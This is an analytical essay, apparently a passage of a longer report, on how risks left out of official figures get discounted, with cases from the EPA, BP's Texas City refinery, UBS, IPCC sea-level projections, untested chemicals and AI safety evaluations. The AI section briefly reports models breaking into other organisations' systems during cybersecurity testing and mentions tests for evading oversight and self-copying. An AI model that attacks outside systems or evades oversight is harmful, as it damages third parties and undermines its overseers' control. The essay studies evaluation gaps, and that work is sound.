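Two decisions by the EPA under President Trump suggest that moving a benefit from the figures into the text, without a dollar value, can lead readers to give it much less weight.

In 2017 the agency proposed to repeal a rule protecting wetlands. According to Sinden, its new analysis cut the rule's estimated benefits by 85% to 90%, largely by declaring that it could no longer quantify benefits the previous administration had priced. The wetlands were presumably worth as much as before, but the analysis now supported repeal because the benefits that were still priced no longer exceeded the costs.

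In a broader change in January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles (PM2.5). Long-term exposure to these pollutants is linked to asthma, heart and lung disease, and early death, according to *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. The change first appeared in the analysis for a rule on gas turbines at power plants. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reports that it will apply to every proposal from the agency's air office, including the planned repeal of limits on greenhouse gases from power plants.

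The EPA's stated reason was that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, quotes that phrase from the analysis. The concern is fair for any single figure for something as uncertain as the value of cleaner air, but uncertainty is a reason to publish a wide range, not necessarily to publish no value. The institute objects that the agency is attacking peer-reviewed methods it has used for decades.

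The analysis still included the turbine rule's cost to industry, which Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments* puts at about $22.6 million a year. The agency also said it would continue to quantify emissions, so the summary still has numbers on both sides. But a reader can't subtract tonnes of pollution from dollars, and the experiment with awkward scores suggests that numbers have less influence when they are hard to compare. The emissions figures may therefore have less influence than the dollar figure, but this is only an inference, because no experiment by Chang and colleagues tested numbers in different units.

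Carrier Management (2026) reports that the final limits on nitrogen oxides were much weaker than those the Biden administration had proposed, and that critics saw this as demonstrating the risks. The timing doesn't show that the lack of a price on health benefits caused the weaker limits. An administration that already wanted fewer restrictions might have chosen the same limits even with those benefits priced, and might have dropped the prices because they made the limits harder to defend.

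The reader of such an analysis should still distinguish the missing value from one that nobody has ever calculated, because the EPA had been estimating these benefits for decades and knew roughly how large they tended to be. Similarly, if the manager learned that last year's summary gave a percentage for emotional dependence and this year's gave only "moderate concern", she would have good reason to ask for the old figure before signing.

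## Four cases of risks missing from the official figures

Real organisations have set budgets, made investments and planned coastal towns using figures that left out a serious risk. The stakes are much higher than in an experiment, but nobody randomly assigned the decision-makers to different displays, so it is harder to tell whether the figures caused their decisions. The four cases involve an oil refinery, a bank, a sea-level projection and untested chemicals. Most of the evidence comes from the refinery and the bank, because official investigators reconstructed those decisions in detail.

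### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit after maintenance. The liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), all 15 were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed about 120 feet from the base of the stack.

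Engineers distinguish personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls, from process safety, which covers fires, explosions and chemical releases. BP's managers mainly watched a measure of personal safety, the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers each year. In July 2004 the refinery reported its "best ever" rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing business. The rate was also the only safety measure in the site's 2003–2004 bonus scheme, where it determined 10% of the bonus and cost measures determined 50%.

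An injury rate is a very poor measure of the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose neglected maintenance raised a refinery's chance of a major explosion from 1% to 5% a year. There would still be no explosion in 19 years out of 20, and the injury rate in those years could be as low as before.

BP did have some figures on process safety. Incidents in which hazardous material escaped from the refinery's equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Staff recorded these incidents, but BP didn't count them towards managers' performance contracts or bonuses. The risk was also missing from some reports to senior executives. In a 2004 report to BP's chief executive, the refining and marketing business claimed "real advancements" in safety and didn't mention that Texas City had had three major accidents and three deaths that year.

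Many people inside the company knew about the danger. Executives in London had seen a 2002 study that warned of a possible major accident, after more than 80 leaks of oil and gas products at the site in 2000 and 2001. In 2004 three senior BP engineers, including the manager responsible for process safety at Texas City, published an article on accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, warning that measures such as days off work were a poor guide to process safety. On 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, the site's safety plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". On 17 March, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

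BP's refining leaders asked the Texas City refinery to cut its 2005 budget by 25%. When the refinery's head objected, they restored less than half of the cut. They also considered intervening further at the refinery, but the vice president responsible for health and safety in BP's refining business said they decided against it because injury rates had improved.

That statement is the most direct evidence in any of the four cases that a reassuring figure changed a decision. It is still only one executive's explanation, and a company might find it easier to blame a misleading indicator than its budget. But the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, reached a similar conclusion after examining safety at all five of BP's American refineries. Izundu, who covered the panel's report for the trade press, quotes its finding that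 BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. A summary by the U.S. Department of Energy (2007) describes the result as a false sense of confidence.

The executives seem to have inferred that an unfamiliar risk was low because a familiar one was low, and the release manager might make the same inference. BP's regulator, the federal workplace safety agency, may have had a similar problem. The Chemical Safety Board found that the agency concentrated on inspecting sites with high injury rates, which left it less attention for the risk of a catastrophe.

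### Money, bonuses and the refinery's repairs

Budget pressure is the main rival explanation. The refinery's fixed costs fell by 52% between 1992 and 1999, mostly under its previous owner, Amoco, so BP's reading of the injury rate can't have caused most of that decline. In October 2002 the head of refining told BP's refinery managers that the business was in financial "crisis mode". Executives who fully understood the risk might still have cut the budget, especially if they expected the consequences to fall on their successors. Consultants who surveyed the refinery in late 2004 found that managers considered it more acceptable to save money on equipment maintenance because any accident might happen "on someone else's watch".

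BP's executives had also seen warnings beyond the injury rate. In February 2005, two vice presidents attended a presentation that covered the previous year's deaths, overdue safety work and employees' fears about the condition of the equipment. They almost certainly noticed the risk, so if they discounted it, they did so by giving it too little weight.

The 2002 study of the refinery found problems in the infrastructure, such as storage tanks and docks, and in the units that process oil. It recommended $235 million of extra maintenance, mostly for infrastructure. It gave no figure for the process units and recommended another study to find out what they needed. Nobody carried out that study. The repair programme that followed dealt largely with infrastructure, and the 2005 explosion happened in a process unit.

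This looks like quantification fixation, since the managers funded the need that had a price. However, they may have put infrastructure first because it was in worse condition. In a 2003 assessment, its reliability scores were among the lowest on the site.

Another change at the refinery suggests that incentives mattered even when managers could see the figures. Managers tracked the share of safety work from process-safety reviews that was finished on time. In 2003 BP stopped using this measure to calculate bonuses but kept tracking it. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process safety manager linked the fall to the change in bonuses. Tight budgets may have contributed, but a missing figure cannot explain the decline. A company that adds a measure to its safety summary might see little change if it still pays people for something else.

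### Hedged mortgages at UBS

UBS, a Swiss bank, wrote off about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, mostly on investments linked to American mortgages. According to *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's public summary of its investigation, UBS did not know the size or nature of the risk it was taking until August 2007.

UBS packaged mortgage-backed investments into securities and divided each package into slices. If borrowers stopped paying, the lower slices took the first losses. The top slice, called "super senior", had the highest credit rating, AAA, and paid so little interest that other investors did not much want it, so UBS kept many of these slices. It held about $50 billion of them just before the crisis, and they became its largest single source of losses.

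The bank judged its trading risks mainly by value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio would lose over a set period, barring unusually bad conditions. It bought protection against losses on the super senior slices. Its models treated the protected slices as adding nothing to value at risk, so those slices didn't appear in the main internal risk reports. But some of the protection covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses.

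Suppose the bank held $1 billion of super senior slices and had protection for the first 4%, or $40 million. If the slices lost 30% of their value, the bank would lose $300 million and recover $40 million. It would absorb the other $260 million, although its risk reports had shown no risk.

The people who traded these slices knew how many they held. Senior managers at UBS saw only net figures, which left out hedged holdings, and nobody gave them an overview of the bank's total exposure to risky mortgages. In August 2007, the bank had 173.8 billion Swiss francs of positions that would lose money if the American mortgage market fell, and 66.1 billion of positions that would gain.

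The warnings inside UBS were weaker than those inside BP. The bank's research analysts published pessimistic material about the mortgage market, including a presentation to investors called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. Internal auditors did tell a risk committee that AAA mortgage slices could lose value much more suddenly than AAA government bonds. The committee asked for a detailed analysis of the bank's positions, but the analysis was ready only after the crisis had begun. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that the bank's risk controllers had recognised the danger and deliberately ignored it.

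UBS kept adding super senior slices in the second quarter of 2007. According to the Commission, managers in the bond business considered asking for permission to take more risk. Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management* describes the mortgage teams as actually asking for higher limits while the bank's own analysts were warning about the market. In March 2007 a risk committee had postponed firm limits on the size of the bank's balance sheet, which could have restrained the purchases however safe they looked in the models.

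During the same period, UBS's leaders repeatedly rejected requests for higher risk limits and turned down various loans to heavily indebted companies. The bank refused risks that appeared in its figures while building up an enormous one that didn't, which suggests that the missing figures mattered. But those loans didn't have AAA ratings, and trust in the ratings could by itself explain the difference.

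### Would a full report have changed UBS's mind?

The traders who built up the super senior holdings believed they could sell $50 billion of them at short notice. They already knew the total, so listing it in a risk report would probably not have changed their view. Rating agencies, competitors and regulators also mistakenly believed that super senior slices were safe.

Executives further up had less information. The Commission concluded that the net figures made it practically impossible for senior risk managers to see how large the risk was. A gross figure of $50 billion might have prompted them to ask what would happen if the rating was wrong, though the labels "AAA" and "hedged" beside it might also have reassured them.

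In either case, much of the executives' mistake was ignorance, not discounting, because they had seen little to suggest that the hedged holdings were dangerous. But they had been discussing the rapid growth of the balance sheet since 2005, and stress tests were their main tool for managing risk. The bank had considered harsher assumptions for its risk models and rejected them as unrealistic, and executives could have asked what those assumptions were.

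The Commission also describes other pressures. UBS wanted its investment bank to catch up with competitors, and it lent money internally so cheaply that low-yielding investments became profitable. Senior managers were busy closing Dillon Read Capital Management, a separate investment business, during the months when they could still have reduced the mortgage holdings. *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* reports that UBS later removed US mortgages from its daily value-at-risk figure because it no longer considered the measure suitable for them.

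The release manager, who has the relatives' messages, is in a position more like that of BP's executives than that of UBS's.

### A sea-level range with the gap printed beside it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected in its 2007 report that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s. The IPCC stated in the heading above the figures that they excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. Ice sheets in Greenland and Antarctica can slide into the sea faster as the climate warms, and the models of the time could not represent this properly.

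Besides flagging the gap, the IPCC gave some idea of its size. The projections assumed ice would keep flowing at the rate observed between 1993 and 2003. If the flow increased in line with temperature, the top of the range would rise by another 10 to 20 centimetres. The IPCC added that it could not rule out larger increases and did not know enough to give an upper limit.

The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and his co-authors warned in *Science* that year that numerical estimates tend to become fixed in policymakers' minds. A planner who remembered "59 centimetres" and forgot the heading would have mistaken the top of an incomplete range for the worst case. Their warning was a prediction, so it is not evidence of how policymakers actually behaved.

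The Australian state of New South Wales did take account of the warning, and planned for a higher sea-level rise as a result. In 2009 it told coastal planners to prepare for a rise of 90 centimetres by 2100. Its officials started with the IPCC's 59 centimetres, added 20 for faster ice flow and 14 for regional differences, and rounded the total of 93 down to 90.

However, the officials added only the part of the gap for which the IPCC had supplied a number, and nothing for the possibility of larger increases. They may have had good reason to stop there, since a higher benchmark would have restricted building on more land and nobody could say how likely a larger rise was. They may also have found it easier to add a number than an open-ended warning. One state's calculation is not enough to distinguish between these explanations or to show how planners elsewhere read the range.

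### Chemicals without test results

*Science and Decisions* (2009), a US National Research Council review of the EPA's risk assessment methods, pointed out that the agency in effect assumed untested chemicals posed no risk. When the EPA lacks data on a question, it relies on standard assumptions called defaults. Some of these are written down, such as the assumption that a chemical that causes cancer in animals may also do so in people. The assumption about untested chemicals was one of those the agency had never written down.

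An EPA assessment can count inadequately tested chemicals as harmless even if nobody at the agency believes they are. At a polluted site, assessors can divide people's exposure to each chemical by the level considered safe and add up the results. A total above 1 is a reason for concern. Suppose a site contains ten chemicals, and the six with adequate test results add up to 0.8. The other four have no established safe level, so they add nothing and the site appears acceptable. If each actually contributed 0.06, the total would be 1.04.

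The assessors know which chemicals they have left out and may list them in the text, but a manager who compares the total with the limit gives those chemicals no weight. Unlike the executives at UBS, this manager could find the omission by reading further.

Untested chemicals may also have stayed in use because of the law. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA generally had to show that a chemical might be dangerous, or that people were exposed to large amounts of it, before requiring a company to test it. The danger was often difficult to show without tests. Officials could therefore believe that many untested chemicals were harmful and still be unable to give that risk any weight in policy.

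The EPA didn't always enter zero for untested chemicals. When a company proposed a new chemical that hadn't been tested, the agency's scientists often estimated its toxicity from tested chemicals with a similar structure. These estimates could be wrong, but they gave the agency a figure to use in its calculation.

### Hidden, known and printed gaps

| Case | Figure people relied on | Risk it left out | Who could see the gap | Main rival explanation |
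|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City | Injury rate | A major explosion | Many managers and staff | Budget pressure and bonuses |
| UBS | Value at risk | Losses on "hedged" mortgage slices | Mainly the traders | Trust in AAA ratings |
| Sea level | 18 to 59 cm | Faster ice flow | Any reader of the table | Cost of planning for more |
| Untested chemicals | Total for tested chemicals | Harm from the others | The assessors and careful readers | Legal limits on testing |

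In the four cases, decisions did not improve steadily as gaps became easier to see. UBS's executives had little chance to respond to a gap that was largely hidden from them. BP's executives knew much more and still intervened too little. New South Wales responded to a printed warning, but the EPA continued its treatment of untested chemicals even though its own assessors knew about it.

People who knew about a gap also had different powers to act on it in each organisation. BP's process safety manager understood the problem but did not control the refinery's budget, whereas the officials in New South Wales could write their own benchmark. A warning in a safety summary may similarly achieve little if the people who understand it cannot delay the release.

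### Cases chosen because something went wrong

Texas City and UBS are well known because they ended so badly. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025), published for the explosion's twentieth anniversary, quotes a description of the accident as "so iconic and impactful" that everyone in the chemical industry should know about it. Refineries that relied on their injury rates and went a decade without a major accident do not become the subject of 300-page reports.

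This makes it difficult to judge how dangerous such reliance is. Suppose 100 refineries judge their safety by injury rates and two of them explode, while one explodes among 100 that use better measures. Investigators would study the three explosions and find that two of the refineries had relied on injury rates. They would not see the 98 refineries that made the same mistake without a disaster. The Baker panel's findings are a small real example. The panel concluded that BP had misread injury rates across all five of its American refineries, but only Texas City had an explosion on this scale.

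The Baker panel found serious process-safety problems at all five refineries. Managers can discount a risk for years without an accident, so the other four refineries do not show that the misreading was harmless. A disaster is also weak evidence that managers discounted the risk, since they can judge a risk correctly and still have an accident.

The sea-level and chemical cases drew attention because critics objected to how scientists and regulators presented risks, not because of a single disaster. This avoids the bias of selecting cases because a disaster occurred, but it introduces another bias, because critics look for examples that support their complaint.

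### Judging with hindsight

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission repeatedly acknowledged that it was judging UBS in retrospect. It thought some of the management decisions that turned out badly had been justified at the time, and accepted that nobody could have foreseen how quickly the crisis would develop. The auditors' remark about AAA slices looks like the most important warning now that the losses are known, but in the meeting it was one of several points in an analysis of a different business's losses.

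Hindsight is less of a problem at Texas City, because employees wrote the most striking warnings before the explosion. But the warnings supported different remedies. In 2001 the refinery's managers predicted that a worker would die within three or four years unless safety improved, but they blamed 90% of injuries on unsafe acts by workers. Someone who believed the managers might have spent more on training people to follow rules, as the refinery did, and less on old equipment.

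Investigators also tend to find the kinds of causes they look for. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board modelled its investigation on the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which had emphasised organisational causes. That made sense for preventing other accidents, but it gave investigators little reason to estimate how much the injury rate had mattered compared with the budget.

The UBS evidence has a similar limitation. The bank investigated itself first and did not try to work out how much each cause contributed. The Commission then made its own inquiries and confirmed the bank's conclusions. Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs* explains that the report UBS published for shareholders is an overview of the one it gave the regulator. The three documents agree partly because they draw on the same investigation.

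### People who acted without a figure

In 1999 BP told all its refineries to cut their cash costs by 25%. The head of one refinery thought this was unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to make the full cut. The Texas City refinery came close to the target. Both refineries belonged to a company that closely watched costs and injury rates, so that focus did not determine how much a refinery cut. The manager who refused may have run a refinery in worse condition, or may have been more willing to argue with head office in London.

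Some of UBS's competitors began reducing their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006, while UBS was still expanding. This is weaker evidence that missing figures were unimportant, because those banks may have had risk reports that showed their total holdings. If so, their decisions would suggest that better figures lead to better decisions. The Commission does not describe what figures their executives could see.

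The head of the Texas City refinery also acted on more than the injury rate. He commissioned the survey of the refinery's safety culture, accepted its findings and persuaded BP to restore part of the 2005 budget. But six days before the explosion, he told supervisors that their safety performance might be the best ever. He knew about the survey's warnings of catastrophic accidents and the good injury rate at the same time, and he reported both.

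## AI safety evaluations: what they leave untested and what readers take from them

The release manager's one-page summary is invented, but AI companies publish much longer summaries with many of their new models, and outside groups rank the models using their own tests. Researchers have measured what some of these tests cover, but they have done much less research on what readers conclude from the results.

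### System cards and leaderboards

A model card describes one AI model, including how its developer trained it, its intended use and its test results. A system card also covers the product around the model, such as the filters that block dangerous requests. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), model cards date from 2018, and Meta later formalised the idea of system cards because much of the risk depends on the whole product. A large developer's system card usually reports tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and explains why the company considers the model safe enough to release.

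Developers don't always fill in the parts of a model card about risk. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, where developers often prioritized training details and neglected evaluations and environmental effects.

A safety leaderboard ranks different models by their results on the same tests. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes one called the Systemic Risk Index, which grades nine developers from F− to A+ on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. All four come from the EU's Code of Practice, which developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI law.

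### What public tests cover

Leaderboards and system cards rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that regulators increasingly use them too. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well six public benchmarks, with 194,955 questions in total, cover the 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that the EU code lists for developers to evaluate. A language model labelled each question with the capabilities or tendencies that the question tested, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

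No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research, and only five tested its ability to act autonomously. More than 100,000 tested its tendency to "hallucinate", or present false information as fact. Prandi and colleagues then worked out which questions were relevant to each of the code's four main risks, counting some questions towards more than one.

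| Risk | Questions counted towards it | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on persuading or deceiving people |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of these weapons |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on attacking computer systems |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading human oversight |

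The manipulation figure, "88.2% covered", is the most misleading. It is high because Prandi and colleagues treated hallucination and bias as components of manipulation. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and any wrong answer about a fact counted as a hallucination. A model could answer every history question correctly and still be very good at persuading a lonely person to hand over their savings. The figure is another weak proxy, and readers who see it have no reason to suspect a gap.

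The loss-of-control figure has a similar weakness. Of its 844 questions, 813 concern whether a model's aims conflict with human intentions, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

The zeros cover only six public benchmarks, and developers also use other tests. Prandi and colleagues reviewed company documents and found that OpenAI and Anthropic also used SecureBio, a biosecurity test outside the six. They also note that expert red teaming, in which specialists try to provoke harmful behaviour, complements fixed questions. Their study therefore shows that readers can learn almost nothing about some serious risks from these benchmarks, but developers may have tested for those risks in other ways.

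Even a benchmark on the right subject may give misleading results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that models may have trained on the test questions, which inflates their scores, and that automated tests in controlled settings often fail to predict real-world performance. It adds that nobody maintains a complete, up-to-date overview of what AI systems can do, so policymakers have to piece one together from many sources. This makes gaps harder to notice, because no single document is expected to be complete.

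### What companies plan to look for

Evaluators may also leave out a harm because their company never planned to look for it. Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify and manage the most severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%.

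Companies scored especially low on finding risks that no one has yet identified. No company scored above 10% for committing to a process that would identify new kinds of risk. For monitoring released products to find such risks, nine of the 12 scored 10% or less, while Meta and Cohere scored 50%. Ten companies scored 10% or less for explaining how they would add a newly discovered risk to their assessments, though Meta scored 75%.

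These scores measure written commitments, and a company might do more or less than it has committed to in its framework. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write one of the 12 frameworks, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. Some of the results are also out of date, because Anthropic released a new version of its framework in February 2026.

OpenAI and Meta are unusual in giving criteria for including a risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. A company applying these criteria might leave out a risk because it thinks the risk isn't severe or because it has no good way to measure it, and only the first reason would be reassuring. Emotional dependence could be left out simply because it is hard to measure or develops gradually, so the manager should conclude very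 little from its omission.

Unlike most of the other companies, Cohere explains why it excludes some risks, namely radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of AI systems copying themselves. It argues that research on how likely these are still uses immature methods and often doesn't explain clearly how the harm would occur. Weak research may be a good reason not to set a threshold, but it isn't evidence that the risks are small.

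### What a single grade can hide

The Systemic Risk Index lets readers examine the scores behind its grades. Emmerson and colleagues ran 1,188 test items from 19 benchmarks on 18 models. They reworded each item in several ways and also placed it in a realistic scenario that gave the model a job and supporting documents. Readers can see either a model's average score across these versions or a "worst-case" score, which counts only its lowest result on each item.

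Google's Gemma 4 31B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B both average about 72 out of 100, but in the worst-case view, Gemma scores about 50 and Llama about 36. Someone who saw only the averages would think the two were equally safe.

The grades for the four risks look alike but are based on very different amounts of evidence. The expanded row on harmful manipulation lists 11 sets of results, while the row on loss of control lists a single set. That set comes from forced-choice questions that test the model for goals such as power or survival, which is a fairly indirect way to find out whether people could shut the model down.

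Some results appear on the dashboard but don't affect the grades. In the worst-case view, Anthropic's models get an A− for weapons because they score 94.4 and 77.0 on two benchmarks of dangerous requests. A third benchmark asks multiple-choice questions about making weapons and counts correct answers against the model, and all nine developers get an F or F− on it. Emmerson and colleagues leave it out of the grade, presumably because a model can know how a weapon works and still refuse to help build one. That is reasonable, but the knowledge would matter if somebody found a way around the refusals. Counting all three benchmarks equally would lower Anthropic's weapons score from 85.7 to about 60.

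If the manager used this dashboard, the closest match to her missing row would be DarkBench, a benchmark that uses test conversations to check, among other things, whether a model flatters users or steers them into staying longer. It is one of the 11 results under harmful manipulation, so she would see it only if she expanded that row. DarkBench measures behaviour that might encourage dependence, but not how many users become dependent.

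Many readers of AI safety evaluations won't read the details. One person interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) wondered how many people on the job would read a whole model card in advance. All the policy specialists interviewed for *Evaluation Cards* (2026) said that people in their field need clear takeaways because they have little time for technical details. The paper proposes a short summary of each benchmark, with a line for its "main caveat". These summaries should help readers interpret existing tests, but a harm without a benchmark would have no summary and therefore no caveat.

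### Twenty-one readers of a dashboard

The people who design safety scores know that readers may misunderstand them. *AILuminate* (2025), which introduces a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, lists possible problems, including that readers may see scores with no indication of uncertainty or may not understand how a chart presents the scores. Its suggested remedies include prominent disclaimers and trials with the intended users.

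In a small trial of this kind, Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the Systemic Risk Index freely and then rate 13 statements from 1 to 5. The table paraphrases seven of the statements.

| Statement | People answering 4 or 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear whether a higher score is better or worse | 20 of 21 | 4.62 |
| I understand what the score represents | 20 of 21 | 4.33 |
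| I can tell whether I am seeing an average or a worst case | 17 of 21 | 4.19 |
| I can easily find the source, method and limitations behind a score | 15 of 21 | 3.76 |
| The dashboard makes clear that one overall score cannot show a company is "safe" | 12 of 21 | 3.67 |
| I can tell a missing measurement from poor performance | 12 of 21 | 3.62 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 of 21 | 3.24 |

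This is the most direct evidence about how people interpret the gaps in a summary of AI safety tests. Nearly all of these readers felt they understood the score, but they were much less sure about its limits, even though this dashboard does more than most to explain them. We would expect this pattern if omission neglect also affects readers of AI evaluations.

However, the survey doesn't show that anyone discounted an unmeasured harm. It measured how well people thought they understood the dashboard, which the researchers acknowledge isn't the same as how well they understood it. Some of the ten who felt sure about what the score leaves out could have been wrong, and someone who had completely overlooked the gaps might have answered 5. Those who felt unsure might have been the more careful readers, since knowing that they couldn't tell what was missing gave them a reason to be cautious.

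The statement about missing measurements also concerns a different mistake. A person who confuses a missing measurement with poor performance would give an unmeasured harm too much weight rather than discount it. People judge the dashboard when they respond to the statement about overall scores. A reader could know that one number can't prove a company safe and still think the dashboard doesn't make this clear.

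The researchers recruited whoever was convenient and collected no identifying information, so we don't know whether any participants make decisions about AI. Even in a random sample, ten out of 21 would be compatible with a true share from about 28% to 68%. No comparison group saw a fuller or shorter dashboard, and nobody had to choose, approve or reject a model. The survey therefore gives some evidence about whether readers notice limits, but none about how they weigh a missing harm or what they decide.

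Another small study suggests that readers can find gaps when a task encourages them to look. In *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), 21 people familiar with AI assessed a product using a tool that matched it with past AI incidents. Their feedback led the researchers to add 13 considerations missing from the tool, including which vulnerable groups a product might affect. This study had no comparison group either, and people who know that researchers want feedback have a reason to look for omissions.

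### A harm that left the list

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, originally included persuasion among its tracked categories. OpenAI removed that category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political uses of its products and investigating misuse.

Stelling and colleagues criticise OpenAI for not explaining why the risks it excludes fail its criteria. Persuasion might fail the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because changing many people's minds usually takes time and the company could intervene along the way. It would be harder to argue that persuasion isn't measurable, since OpenAI had been rating it.

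As with the dollar values that the EPA removed in 2026, a reader who knows the category's history has a specific reason to ask about the gap, but a new reader may not know the category existed.

Other evaluators still cover harmful manipulation. The EU's code includes it among its four main risks, and Google DeepMind's framework includes it too. DeepMind's was the only one of the 12 frameworks to cover all four risk areas that Stelling and colleagues had suggested. In the worst-case view of the Systemic Risk Index, seven of the nine developers have their lowest score in manipulation. OpenAI's models score 55.4 on manipulation and between 64.4 and 82.4 on the other three risks.

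A 55 for manipulation isn't necessarily worse than a 64 for loss of control, because each risk has its own benchmarks. The scores therefore don't show that OpenAI dropped the category it should have worried about most. Several of the manipulation results concern political attitudes, such as how favourably a model rates democratic and autocratic leaders. The one closest to persuasion tests whether a model agrees to act as a persuader for an unethical goal, and OpenAI's models do fairly well on it, with 79.2. None of the 11 results shows how often a model changes anyone's mind.

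So this dashboard has no direct replacement for the missing category, but we can't infer from this that OpenAI neglected the risk. Its managers may have believed that watching how people use a product would reveal manipulation better than tests before release. To show that they discounted persuasion, we would need to know what information they had and whether removing the category changed any decision.

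### Harm done during testing

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. People usually think of testing as a way to find harm before it reaches anyone, so a reader may not consider whether the testing itself is dangerous.

The EU's list of 22 capabilities and tendencies has no separate entry for harm during testing. Neither does the Systemic Risk Index, although Emmerson and colleagues published it after the disclosures. A few entries are related, since a model that is good at attacking computers and can act autonomously is presumably more dangerous to test. But the danger also depends on how well the laboratory isolates its tests, which a table of the model's scores doesn't show.

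Safety frameworks are a more natural place to look because they cover a company's own precautions. Stelling and colleagues scored them on containment, which includes measures to stop people from stealing a model or the model from copying itself elsewhere. Amazon scored highest with 74%, while xAI and Naver scored 0%. These scores mainly concern protecting the model, but a model could attack an outside system without leaving the company's computers. California's law on advanced AI goes a little further by requiring large developers to describe how they manage risks from models they use internally.

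The lack of a separate line is weak evidence that companies ignored the danger, because isolating a test is partly an engineering task, and a company could check the isolation carefully without mentioning it in a public document about the model. The gap also looks more obvious after the disclosures than it did before, just as the auditors' remark about AAA slices does after the losses at UBS.

### A short card against a full report

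The best evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigned officials, buyers or users to see different system cards or safety scores and measured their decisions. No such experiment has turned up among recent preprints on AI evaluation, although one may exist elsewhere. In the closest study, Bogucka and colleagues designed a one-page "impact assessment card" and compared it with a full report containing the same kinds of information.

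The study's 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each person read about two imaginary supermarket systems, one that used face recognition at the checkout and one that read number plates in the car park. They saw a card for one system and a report for the other. After reading each one, they wrote an email recommending or opposing the system.

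Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which format each writer had used. Emails that compliance experts wrote from the card averaged 3.59, compared with 2.31 for the report, and took about seven and a half minutes instead of ten. Developers and members of the public also wrote better emails in less time with the card. Part of this advantage may come from the scoring, which rewarded emails for covering topics, such as risks and mitigations, that the card set out clearly.

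Both formats described the same risks, so the study couldn't test what happens when a summary omits one. The researchers measured the quality of the emails but did not measure whether the card made people more likely to recommend a system. An email could earn full marks for recommending a product based on everything in the card, even if the card omitted the most serious harm.

Some participants did wonder what was missing. One developer found the card rather simple and felt that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues also describe an earlier test in which non-experts found short model cards easier to understand than long ones, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short ones. Readers may therefore sometimes treat brevity as a warning sign, which would make them less likely to discount unmeasured harms. Wilson and colleagues are concerned instead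 that the impact card's designers give little guidance on how to describe the different aspects of a risk.

Experiments with labels provide some further evidence, although a label contains much less information than a system card. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI. The word used made no significant difference to how people judged three scenarios, but those who read "trustworthy" thought the technology was easier to use and more benevolent. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports that earlier studies disagree about whether trust labels for AI increase trust.

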